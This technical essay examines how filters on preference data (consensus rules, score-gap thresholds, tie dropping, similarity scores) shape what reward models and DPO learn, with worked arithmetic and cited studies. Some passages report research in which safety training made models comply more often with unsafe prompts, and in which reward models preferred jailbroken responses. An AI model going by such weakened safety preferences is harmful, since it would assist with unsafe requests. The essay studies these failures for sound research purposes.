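*UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a consensus rule to Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of judgments about street-view images from 56 cities. People saw two images and said which place looked safer, for example, or that the two were equal. The rule kept a pair if it had at least two votes and more than half of them agreed. Of the 360,095 safety pairs, 1,412 (0.4%) passed.

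Disagreement explains very little of this loss. Elsewhere, *UrbanAlign* counts 1,950 safety pairs with at least two votes. If both counts use the same votes, the rule removed 358,145 pairs because they had a single vote and only 538 because they had no majority. The counts may come from different versions of the data, so this split is approximate. The rule removed 28% of the pairs with at least two votes. The same calculation gives 13% for judgments of which place looks more depressing, the lowest of the six categories.

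If chance decided which pairs received a second vote, dropping those with only one vote wastes data but leaves the log-odds unchanged. Dropping the 538 split pairs does change the log-odds. A developer could avoid this distortion and most of the data loss by training on every vote.

Preference datasets for language models often have several labels per pair by design, so disagreement causes more of the data loss. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, even though the annotators were a small group of PhD students, who may think more alike than the public. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the five most active annotators of a dataset of Reddit summaries. At least one of them dissented on 49% of the pairs, so a unanimity rule would discard about half of the data.

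### What vote counts cannot show

A 60/40 split can arise in several ways. Everyone may lean slightly towards A and answer inconsistently, or 60% may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Many people may also have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these cases. They describe each question with three quantities:

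- μ, the average preference, is the probability of a vote for A minus the probability of a vote for B. It is 0.2 for a 60/40 split.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people in their own average preference.
- α is the probability that a person has no preference between the two responses.

If each annotator gives one forced choice, the votes determine only μ. Any values of τ and α are possible as long as α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². An even split, for example, could come from a population that answers at random (τ = 0, α = 0), one with two firmly opposed halves (τ = 1, α = 0) or one in which nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). More annotators give a more precise estimate of μ but do not help tell these populations apart.

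Asking the same people twice reveals τ, because

τ = 2 × (rate at which two different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer)

Letting annotators abstain shows a developer α, the share that tie models are meant to describe. The developer needs both abstentions and repeated labels to recover all three quantities.

Data on repeated labels are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated their judgments after three days preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the same rate applied to a question that splits people 60/40, two different people would disagree 48% of the time, and one person would disagree with their own earlier answer 32% of the time. τ would then be 0.32, a third of its maximum of 0.96.

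The 60/40 split in votes could come from a population in which two-thirds prefer A, one-third prefer B, and everyone mistakenly picks the response they don't prefer 20% of the time. Without those mistakes, the votes would split 67/33, so the 77/23 split among pairs on which all three annotators agree overstates the preference for A. But the 60/40 split could also come from a population in which everyone prefers A and mistakenly picks B 40% of the time. In that case, the filter brings the data closer to the population's actual preference, but the filtered data still understates it.

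*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes dividing the variance in labels in a similar way. It attributes one part to people who contradict themselves over time or when the wording or order changes, and the other to people who answer consistently but differently from one another.

Applying the theorem to real data would be expensive because it requires many labels per question. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous labels per question and up to 64 repeated pairs of labels. Preference datasets with several annotators usually have three to five labels per preference pair, so a developer would have to pool similar preference pairs and assume that people disagree on them for the same reasons. The researchers also warn that persistent disagreement need not reflect different values, since two people may keep reading the instructions differently.

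### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes from two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000 before its agreement filter. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

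They then read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table shows the most common.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
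| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because most paired responses differ in length whether or not annotators agree, and the researchers did not report the same analysis for pairs with high agreement. Some dissent in the last row may also be mistaken, since annotators can miss a factual error.

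Their reward models provide better evidence that at least some of the disagreement depends on the content. One of them, which predicts the whole distribution of ratings from the text, ranked a diverging pair in HelpSteer2 as more divisive than an agreed one about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The text would not help predict disagreement caused only by wrong clicks that were equally likely on every pair.

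Ordinary reward models performed slightly worse than chance on this test, even when trained on every individual label. One trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 apart when they strongly disagreed. Keeping contested pairs is therefore not enough to teach a standard reward model that people are divided, and an agreement filter may remove information that the model would have used poorly anyway.

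Benchmarks scored by a judging model are unlikely to reveal the loss. On MultiPref, a judging model picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When one response in a diverging pair complied with the request and the other refused, the judging model favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model that has learned to take one side of a contested question can therefore score well on these benchmarks.

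### When a minority has more at stake

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the model, such as who the annotator was. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the others, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college.

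Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for each of them but 20 points better for each of the other 20%. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 3.2 points, yet 80% of the labels are against it. A unanimity rule with three annotators keeps 52% of these pairs, and 98.5% of the remaining labels are against mentioning the grant. The filter raises the ratio of labels for the worse answer to labels for the better one from 4:1 to 64:1.

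Removing the filter would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. This ranking doesn't directly account for how much each person gains or loses. They also show that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

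One of their results favours treating disagreement as noise. If hidden differences between people affect every response independently and to the same degree, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit. They also caution that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Instructions to annotators can also create hidden context. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred a jailbroken response to a safe one for 4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. If every pair had both kinds of label, a unanimity rule would drop the pairs in which the more helpful response was also the more harmful one, and those pairs show the model how to handle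 conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How often the dissenting label is right

Filtering makes sense when dissent is mostly error. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because a single dissent among three may be a wrong click. It cites an estimate that two annotators might be 100 times less likely to both make a random mistake than one is alone. This would be true if annotators made mistakes independently on 1% of items. At the 20% rate in the earlier example, two annotators would both err only five times less often than one, so a second dissenting vote would be much weaker evidence of a real difference of opinion.

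*Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that dropping the least attentive 20% of annotators before DPO raised the win rate over the starting model by roughly 5%. The labels came from simulated users, some of whom were designed to be careless, so there was no legitimate minority view to remove. This kind of filter removes annotators instead of pairs, so it keeps disagreements among careful annotators in the data. It can still remove minority views if the developer judges carefulness by how often an annotator agrees with the others.

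The other experiment tested the strict filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which uses reward models instead of votes. People who checked its decisions agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and rejected 92% of the original labels it reversed.

The evidence that dissenting labels are often valid comes mainly from text classification. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, sampled 100 posts with disputed labels from each of two datasets for detecting sexism. An expert judged the disagreement valid for 69% of the posts from one dataset and 76% from the other. GPT-3.5's judgments matched the expert's for 87% of the posts.

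These figures may not apply to preference pairs. A label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it, and one post could fit several categories of sexism, whereas annotators of preference pairs make an overall choice between two responses. Pandya and colleagues also warn that other datasets may contain more noise. Even in theirs, roughly a quarter to a third of the disagreements were noise, so keeping every dissenting label would preserve many mistakes.

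The dissent in their data was also concentrated in certain categories. Five harder-to-recognise categories, including threats and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of the labels when the researchers took the minority's choice for each post, but only 11% when they took the majority's. Dropping minority labels would therefore make these categories rarer.

For the Reddit summaries, Dong and colleagues found that each of the five annotators matched the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, so the dissent came from different people on different pairs rather than from one consistent outsider. It could reflect occasional mistakes or differences of taste that vary from one summary to the next. Nobody labelled the same pair twice, so the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

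Agreement can also reflect pressure to conform. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data annotation and argue that poorly paid workers often give the answers they think the requester wants, because dissent can cost them money. If so, a consensus rule would favor conformity and make the labels look more reliable than they are.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) directly compares ways to handle annotator disagreement, measuring how far training lowered a toxicity score relative to a control model.

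| Labels used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every annotator's rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only items with full consensus | −0.039 |

The consensus rule also leaves less data, which may explain part of its poor result. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both can give one label per item. Averaging preserves how divided the annotators were, and this information seems to have helped. The experiment measured only toxicity, so the same ranking may not hold for helpfulness or factual accuracy, where more of the dissent may be error.

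## What the model does where no pair was kept

When a filter removes a pair, the model gets no direct signal about those two answers, but training can still change how it chooses between them. The size of that change depends on what the removed pair has in common with the pairs that remain.

### A lookup table and a network

Suppose the model is a lookup table with a separate score for every answer to every prompt, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. A DPO step on a kept pair raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves every other score unchanged. Two answers to the same prompt that appear in no kept pair therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model.

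The probabilities of answers that appear in no kept pair can still change, because probabilities must sum to one. If three answers start out equally likely and training moves the scores of two of them by +1 and −1, the third answer's probability falls from 33% to 24%. If the chosen answer starts at 1%, the rejected one at 90% and the third at 9%, the same score changes raise the third to 20%.

A language model uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other answers. Developers rely on this, but it also leads models to produce answers unlike any in the pairs. In the bold-header experiment, a model trained on pairs of three headers against two wrote 81 headers.

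### Directions that training cannot reach

With a linear reward, we can work out exactly which lessons carry over. Describe each response by a list of features φ and let its reward be w·φ, a weighted sum. For a kept pair, let x be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−w·x)·x, so each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of x to the weights. After any number of steps,

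w = w₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

where w₀ is the starting value and each x belongs to a kept pair. The weights can move only within the span of these differences, meaning the directions that can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Any direction at right angles to all the differences keeps its starting value, however long training runs.

For example, suppose people value each correct fact at 1 and don't care about bulleted lists. In every kept pair, the chosen answer has two more facts and one more list, so x = (2, 1) and the true gap is 2. Training that starts from w = (0, 0) reaches w = (0.8, 0.4), which gives every kept pair the correct gap.

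| Dropped comparison | Difference | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more facts and two more lists | (4, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| One more fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| One more list | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| One more fact, two fewer lists | (1, −2) | 1 | 0 |

The comparison in the top row lies inside the span, and the model extrapolates to it correctly because the true reward is linear. The comparison in the bottom row is at right angles to (2, 1), so the model still scores both answers equally, although 73% of people prefer the one with the extra fact. The middle rows combine these two directions, and there the model attributes to lists some of the reward that comes from facts. Keeping a few pairs that differ only in their lists would correct all of these errors.

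Real training follows this rule only loosely. The Adam optimizer rescales the step for each feature, so in this example it would give facts and lists the same weight, 0.67. Weight decay steadily shrinks parameters, even in directions that no pair touches. In a network, the argument holds approximately for small changes if the gradient of the implicit gap replaces x, but larger changes alter the features themselves. Training therefore rarely leaves a network exactly unchanged in a given direction, and if no kept pair varies in that direction, nothing in the data corrects the change.

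### Four answers and two thresholds

A minimum score gap can remove the direct comparison between two answers while leaving an indirect one. If four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, have rewards 0, 0.5, 2 and 4, and the scorer measures the gaps exactly, a threshold of 1.5 removes only the pair A and B. Both are still compared with C and D. A threshold of 3 leaves only D against A and D against B, so C has no comparison.

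The table shows what a lookup table learns if all four scores start at zero. When labels are probabilistic, many people vote on each kept pair and their votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. When labels are certain, the higher-scoring answer always wins.

| Pair | True gap | Threshold 1.5, probabilistic labels | Threshold 1.5, certain labels | Threshold 3, probabilistic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
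| B over A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C over B | 1.5 | 1.5 | Grows without limit | 1 |
| D over C | 2 | 2 | Grows without limit | 2.5 |

At a threshold of 1.5, people prefer C to A 88% of the time and C to B 82% of the time. These shares correspond to log-odds of 2 and 1.5, so the missing gap between A and B is the difference, 0.5.

C beats both A and B every time, so the labels don't determine which of those two should rank higher. The loss approaches zero as C moves far above both, whatever their order. Training puts A and B level in the table only because they started level and appeared equally often. If A had appeared in more pairs than B, it would have lost more often and ended up lower. In the many recipes where the scorer picks the winner, the order of two close answers can therefore depend on how often each was sampled.

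Indirect comparisons also need far more labels. A thousand votes on A against B would estimate their gap with a standard error of 0.07. At a threshold of 3, where both are compared only with D, a thousand votes on each kept pair give a standard error of 0.30. Matching the precision of the direct estimate would take about 43,000 votes in total, because A and B rarely beat D.

At the higher threshold, C keeps its starting score but still ends up in the right place, between B and D. This is partly because a gap rule removes all of an answer's comparisons only if its score is within the threshold of every other answer's score. When the scores are widely spread, such an answer must be near the middle. Quality floors don't ensure this, because they drop answers from the bottom of the scale.

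### When comparisons connect

A Bradley–Terry model that is a lookup table stores a separate reward for each answer. Which rewards the votes can determine depends on a graph with a point for each answer and a line for each compared pair. If the lines connect all the points, unlimited votes determine every reward, up to a constant added to all of them. If the graph is in separate pieces, the votes don't determine how answers in one piece compare with answers in another. With a finite number of votes, the best-fitting gaps between rewards are finite only if, however the answers are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Labels with no randomness always break this condition because the top answer never loses.

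Some connected graphs would split if only a few more pairs were removed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity that applies to both lookup tables and linear rewards. For a lookup table, it is equivalent to the Fiedler value, a number computed from the graph that is zero when the graph is in pieces and rises as the graph becomes harder to cut apart. For the four answers, the Fiedler value is 4 with all six pairs, 2 at a threshold of 1.5, 1 at a threshold of 2 and 0 at a threshold of 3. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when the two answers in each kept pair never differ along some direction. This extends the span argument from a yes-or-no test to a matter of degree. The paper proves an upper limit on the average squared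 error in the learned gaps that doubles each time connectivity halves.

They tested this on 16 synthetic items with a small neural network, changing how the rejected responses were drawn. When nearly all the rejected responses were very poor, or nearly all were very good, connectivity was low and the network ranked items badly. High connectivity did not guarantee good rankings. Strict gap rules tend to pair every good answer with a terrible one, which resembles the case where nearly all the rejected responses were very poor.

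Most preference datasets fail the condition for a lookup table from the start. With one pair per prompt, a dataset of 61,000 pairs is 61,000 separate graphs of two points each. No pair compares a third answer with either of the two, or compares answers to different prompts. What the model learns about other answers therefore depends on features that the prompts share. A filter is more likely to do harm by removing every pair, across all prompts, whose answers differ in a certain way than by removing one pair from a prompt.

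Connectivity can also be computed for real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using a language model's internal representations as features, and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Average learned gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
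| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two safety-related datasets have low connectivity to general chat questions and the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. None of these datasets was filtered, so the measure is still untested for comparing filtering rules.

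### Why DPO can favour answers absent from the data

The DPO loss contains only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it places no limit on the probability of a third answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show this for IPO, a variant of DPO that trains towards a finite gap. For example, the reference model might give three answers equal probability, while the data compare only the first two. If the ideal ratio between those two is 3, then probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% minimise the loss, and so do 3%, 1% and 96%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique when the data cover every answer the reference model can give.

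A lookup table trained from the reference model would end at about 52%, 17% and 30%. Since the loss is the same for all the solutions, the starting point and the training procedure determine which one the table reaches.

Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those a trained model might produce. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) find that DPO needs global coverage, which means every possible response must have at least some minimum probability of entering the data. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which applies to models that stay fairly close to the reference model.

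Their proof uses three answers, of which the reference model gives only two. Suppose DPO learns rewards for those two that are both too low by a small amount ε. Each then gets its ideal probability multiplied by e^(−ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third answer, which no label supported. If ε = 0.01, the third answer gets 9.5% of the probability when β = 0.1 and 2% when β = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it penalizes drift on answers sampled from the model during training, while DPO restrains drift only on the responses in its dataset. Real language models give every response some tiny probability, so the failure of global coverage is a matter of degree, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes enough coverage as hard to expect from any dataset fixed in advance. A filter makes coverage worse because it can only remove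 responses from the data.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO, which adds the missing penalty to DPO. It samples answers from the model during training but needs no labels for them. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49, though it still did worse than full reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO, against 28.4% with DPO. Both methods train on the same pairs, so part of DPO's shortfall seems to come from what happens to answers outside those pairs.

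Movement towards unseen answers is sometimes what a developer wants. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features, Song and colleagues trained on pairs drawn from only 50 of them and left out the best answer. DPO raised the probability of that unseen best answer while the preferred answers in the data became less likely on average. The features had carried the right lesson over. In a second simulation, with 500 answers and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the 250 uncovered answers even though nothing in the data showed whether they were good. (A rise isn't inevitable. In a lookup table that starts with equal probabilities, plain gradient descent would lower the uncovered share, so the result probably depends on the optimizer or the starting model.)

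### What fresh sampling changes

If a model has drifted towards answers its dataset lacks, an obvious remedy is to sample new answers from it and label them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared such online training with offline training on a fixed dataset. Both used the IPO loss and models of 770 million parameters. A preference model trained on the same fixed dataset labelled the online samples, so online training used no extra human judgments. To measure results, the researchers used an 11-billion-parameter model as a substitute for human preferences.

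Online training reached higher peak win rates than offline training on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same distance from the starting model. To find out whether coverage was the reason, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained offline on the shuffled data. This data covered the same answers as the online runs, but offline performance barely improved on three of the datasets. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it came much closer to the online result.

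Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. The order of the pairs matters too, perhaps because a pair is most useful while the model is still likely to write answers like those in it. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits this explanation. Offline training on higher-quality data, built from the finished online model's answers, improved only slightly on the starting model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also found that online training beat training on a fixed dataset, even when both used DPO and only the data differed. Roughly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely raised the win rate, so the advantage seems to come more from fresh answers than from new prompts. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lanchantin and colleagues in which sampling from an updated model every few steps worked as well as sampling at every step, and much better than using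 a fixed dataset.

Fresh sampling can correct some problems caused by filtering but not others. If training on wide gaps has made an odd answer more likely, the next round will sample it, the scorer can give it a low score, and it may become the rejected response in a new pair. The same filter usually applies in each new round, though, so a gap rule will again discard pairs with close scores, and a prompt will again produce no pair if every sample has the same fault. None of these studies varied the filter, so this is a prediction from how the methods work.

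### When both answers become less likely

DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers, and can do so while making both answers less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −10 to −15 and that of the rejected one from −12 to −30, the gap has grown by 13 and the loss has fallen. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

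DPO can make the preferred response less likely even in the simplest possible setting, where a model replies to a statement with one word and is trained on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and raised the probability of versions of "Yes". Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained.

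The cause resembles the span argument. A language model stores a vector for each word, and a word becomes more likely when the model's internal state points in the direction of its vector. Training on this pair moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose one coordinate stands for agreement and another for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The difference is (0.2, −1). A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2, lowers "No" by 0.2 and lowers "Never" by 1.24. Both "No" and "Never" express disagreement, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of it and leaves a small component towards agreement.

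Displacement can be harmless if the gains go to answers as good as the chosen one, as in Song and colleagues' first simulation. The result was worse in a safety training experiment by Razin and colleagues, who sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They always preferred a refusal to a compliant response, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

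To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal vectors over all the words of the chosen response, giving H(c), and do the same for the rejected response, giving H(r). Their similarity measure, the CHES score, is

H(c)·H(r) − H(c)·H(c)

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group of pairs scored, the more probability its chosen responses lost during training, and this order held across all the groups. Training on the lowest-scoring group made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not identify the harmful pairs.

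They then kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length so that the filter wouldn't favour pairs with longer chosen responses. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and they rose more than when all the pairs were kept and a loss term was added to directly raise the chosen response's probability. Less training could explain a smaller fall, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the harm back.

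In this experiment, removing pairs protected behaviour that training on them would have damaged. The pairs with high scores mostly consisted of two refusals or two compliant responses. A developer who scored responses only as refusal or compliance and dropped ties would have removed the same kinds of pairs. This result is compatible with the translation experiments, in which near-ties restrained the model, because those runs mixed near-ties with an equal number of clear pairs, whereas similar responses dominated the safety data.

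Pang and colleagues mention displacement as a reason developers discard pairs with small score gaps. The support for this is indirect, because the CHES score measures something other than the score gap. Two entirely different answers can both score 8, and two nearly identical ones can score far apart if one contains a fatal mistake. A gap rule would drop the first pair, though it may be harmless, and keep the second, which may cause displacement.

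### Where each rule leaves no signal

Few studies have looked directly at the comparisons that a rule removes. In the table, "measured" means that researchers tested the model's behaviour in that region with and without the rule. "Inferred" means that the conclusion rests on theory, simulation or overall scores.

| Rule | Region with little or no direct signal | Evidence about the effect there |
|---|---|---|
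| Dropping ties | Equally good answers | Measured in translation: larger, erratic gaps between near-equal answers |
| Minimum score gap | Close answers, such as an excellent one and a decent one | Inferred: the sweeps report overall win rates |
| Best against worst | Middling answers, and prompts whose samples all score the same | Inferred from overall win rates |
| Quality floor | Prompts with only poor answers | Inferred |
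| Agreement with a scorer | Preferences that people hold and the scorer does not | Inferred from the arithmetic of selection |
| Dropping high-loss pairs | Labels that contradict the model, and demanding tasks | Partly measured: lower mathematics scores in all four models; protection of errors inferred |
| Unanimous annotators | Contested questions, which become rarer | Inferred, apart from one comparison of overall toxicity |
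| Dropping similar responses (CHES) | Choices between two refusals or two compliant answers | Measured for refusal rates, which rose; which refusal the model prefers is unknown |
| Sampling, before any filter | Behaviour that no sampled response shows | Inferred from proofs and simulations |

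## Recovering or measuring what a filter removed

If the dropped pairs had some chance of being kept, a developer can undo the filter by calculation, using weights or an offset to recover the original preferences. If they had no chance, the kept data only bounds those preferences, and narrowing the bounds requires new labels or further assumptions. A different loss can also make some filtering unnecessary.

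### Weighting by the chance of staying

If a survey reaches only one in ten people under 30, an analyst can count each of them ten times. The same correction works for preference pairs. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give each training example the weight

w = P(kept) / P(kept | this example)

Each kept pair's weight is a constant divided by its chance of staying, so only that chance affects its relative weight. A pair with a 10% chance of staying enters the data one time in ten and then counts ten times, so on average it contributes what it would have without a filter. This holds even if the chance of staying depends on the label.

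The proof requires every example to have some chance of passing the filter. Pairs below a threshold have no chance, so their weight would be one divided by zero. Raising the weights of the remaining pairs doesn't help, because none of them can represent a pair below the threshold. *A framework for causal inference* (2020), which covers weighting in medical studies, calls such a gap structural. Neither a larger sample nor knowing the true probabilities would close it.

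A developer can avoid the problem by making the rule partly random. Suppose half of 60,000 candidate pairs fall below the threshold. The developer keeps all 30,000 above it at weight 1 and a random 10% of the rest at weight 10. On average, training then minimises the unfiltered loss while using only 33,000 pairs.

Weighting the pairs increases variance. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each pair's weight. It is roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average.

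| Share of close pairs kept | Weight | Pairs in training | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| 25% | 4 | 37,500 | 24,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 33,000 | 10,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 30,300 | 1,200 |

A hard threshold would leave 30,000 equally weighted pairs. Their average would be more precise than that of the 33,000 weighted ones, but it would cover only comparisons with wide gaps. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) describes the same trade-off in medicine, where restricting a study to patients who could have received either treatment avoids extreme weights but changes the population to which the result applies. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that errors from weighting can become very large when selection is strong.

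Weighting also brings back the reversed labels that are common among close pairs, and counts each one ten times. Another option is to keep the random 10% of close pairs at weight 1, so that they have little influence but still provide some signal. The log-odds are still correct without weights if people supplied the labels, the filter used only the prompt and responses, and the model can express the true rewards. The weights are necessary if the same ratings choose the winner and decide whether the pair stays.

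*InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) speeds up training by randomly skipping examples. In each pass over the data, it skips a random half of the examples with below-average loss and doubles the weight of the other half. It uses the full dataset for the last eighth of training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, it skipped half the data without losing accuracy, while a fixed rule that dropped the same share lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. It also cut the cost of fine-tuning a Llama model on instructions by 20%. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt. Dropping some prompts and answers and rescaling the rest leaves the expected update unchanged.

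Re-drawing the sample on each pass helps less in preference training, which often lasts only one or two passes, so a pair left out of one pass may not appear in a later one. *InfoBatch* also skips examples that the model has already learned, whereas a gap rule drops pairs whose two responses get similar scores.

Weighting works less well when the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines a test of whether models' written reasoning is faithful. The test counts only the problems the models solved. Weighting by each problem's chance of a correct answer, estimated from its number of steps, closed only 23% of the gap between the score on solved problems and the score on all problems. A more flexible estimate closed 34%.

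*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on signs of approval such as whether a user copied an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may dislike it or may have no use for a copy. The method therefore estimates two probabilities, that a user likes the answer and that a user who likes it copies it, and is unbiased if both estimates are right. But the copy rate is only the product of the two. A rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users liked the answer and half of those copied it, or that 30% liked it and all of them copied it. Choosing between these explanations takes further assumptions. A developer who writes a random retention rule avoids this problem because they know the probability of keeping each pair.

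### Subtracting a known shift

When a filter treats the two labels differently, the log-odds among kept pairs shift by log(s₁/s₀). A developer who knows both probabilities can build this shift into the loss so that the model doesn't learn it:

−log σ(d + b), where b = log(s_same / s_opposite)

Here s_same is the chance that the filter keeps the pair with its actual label, and s_opposite is the chance that it would have kept the pair with the opposite label. The offset b accounts for the filter, so the implicit gap d can account for people's preferences.

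The agreement filter keeps every label matching the scorer and 20% of the others, so the offset is log 5, or 1.61, for a match and −1.61 for a mismatch. In the 60–40 example where the scorer matches the majority, the kept labels have log-odds of 2.02. The corrected loss is lowest when d + 1.61 = 2.02, so d is 0.41, the log-odds before filtering. The correction does not restore the discarded information, though. From 100 labels, the filter leaves 60 for A and 8 for B, which raises the standard error of the log-odds from 0.20 to 0.38.

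Fithian and Hastie use the same identity to discard most of a dataset on purpose. Their method, local case-control sampling, works as follows.

1. Fit a rough pilot model that gives a probability q that A wins each comparison.
2. Keep a label with probability 1 − q if A won and q if B won, so that most surprising labels stay and most predictable ones go.
3. Fit a new model to the remaining labels and add the pilot's log-odds to its log-odds.

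Suppose the pilot gives A a 95% chance of winning but the true share is 90%. Out of 1,000 labels, the filter keeps about 45 of the 900 A-wins and 95 of the 100 B-wins. The log-odds of an A-win among the kept labels are log(45/95), or −0.75. Adding the pilot's log-odds of 2.94 gives 2.20, which corresponds to 90%. The method recovers the true share from 14% of the labels, even though the pilot was wrong.

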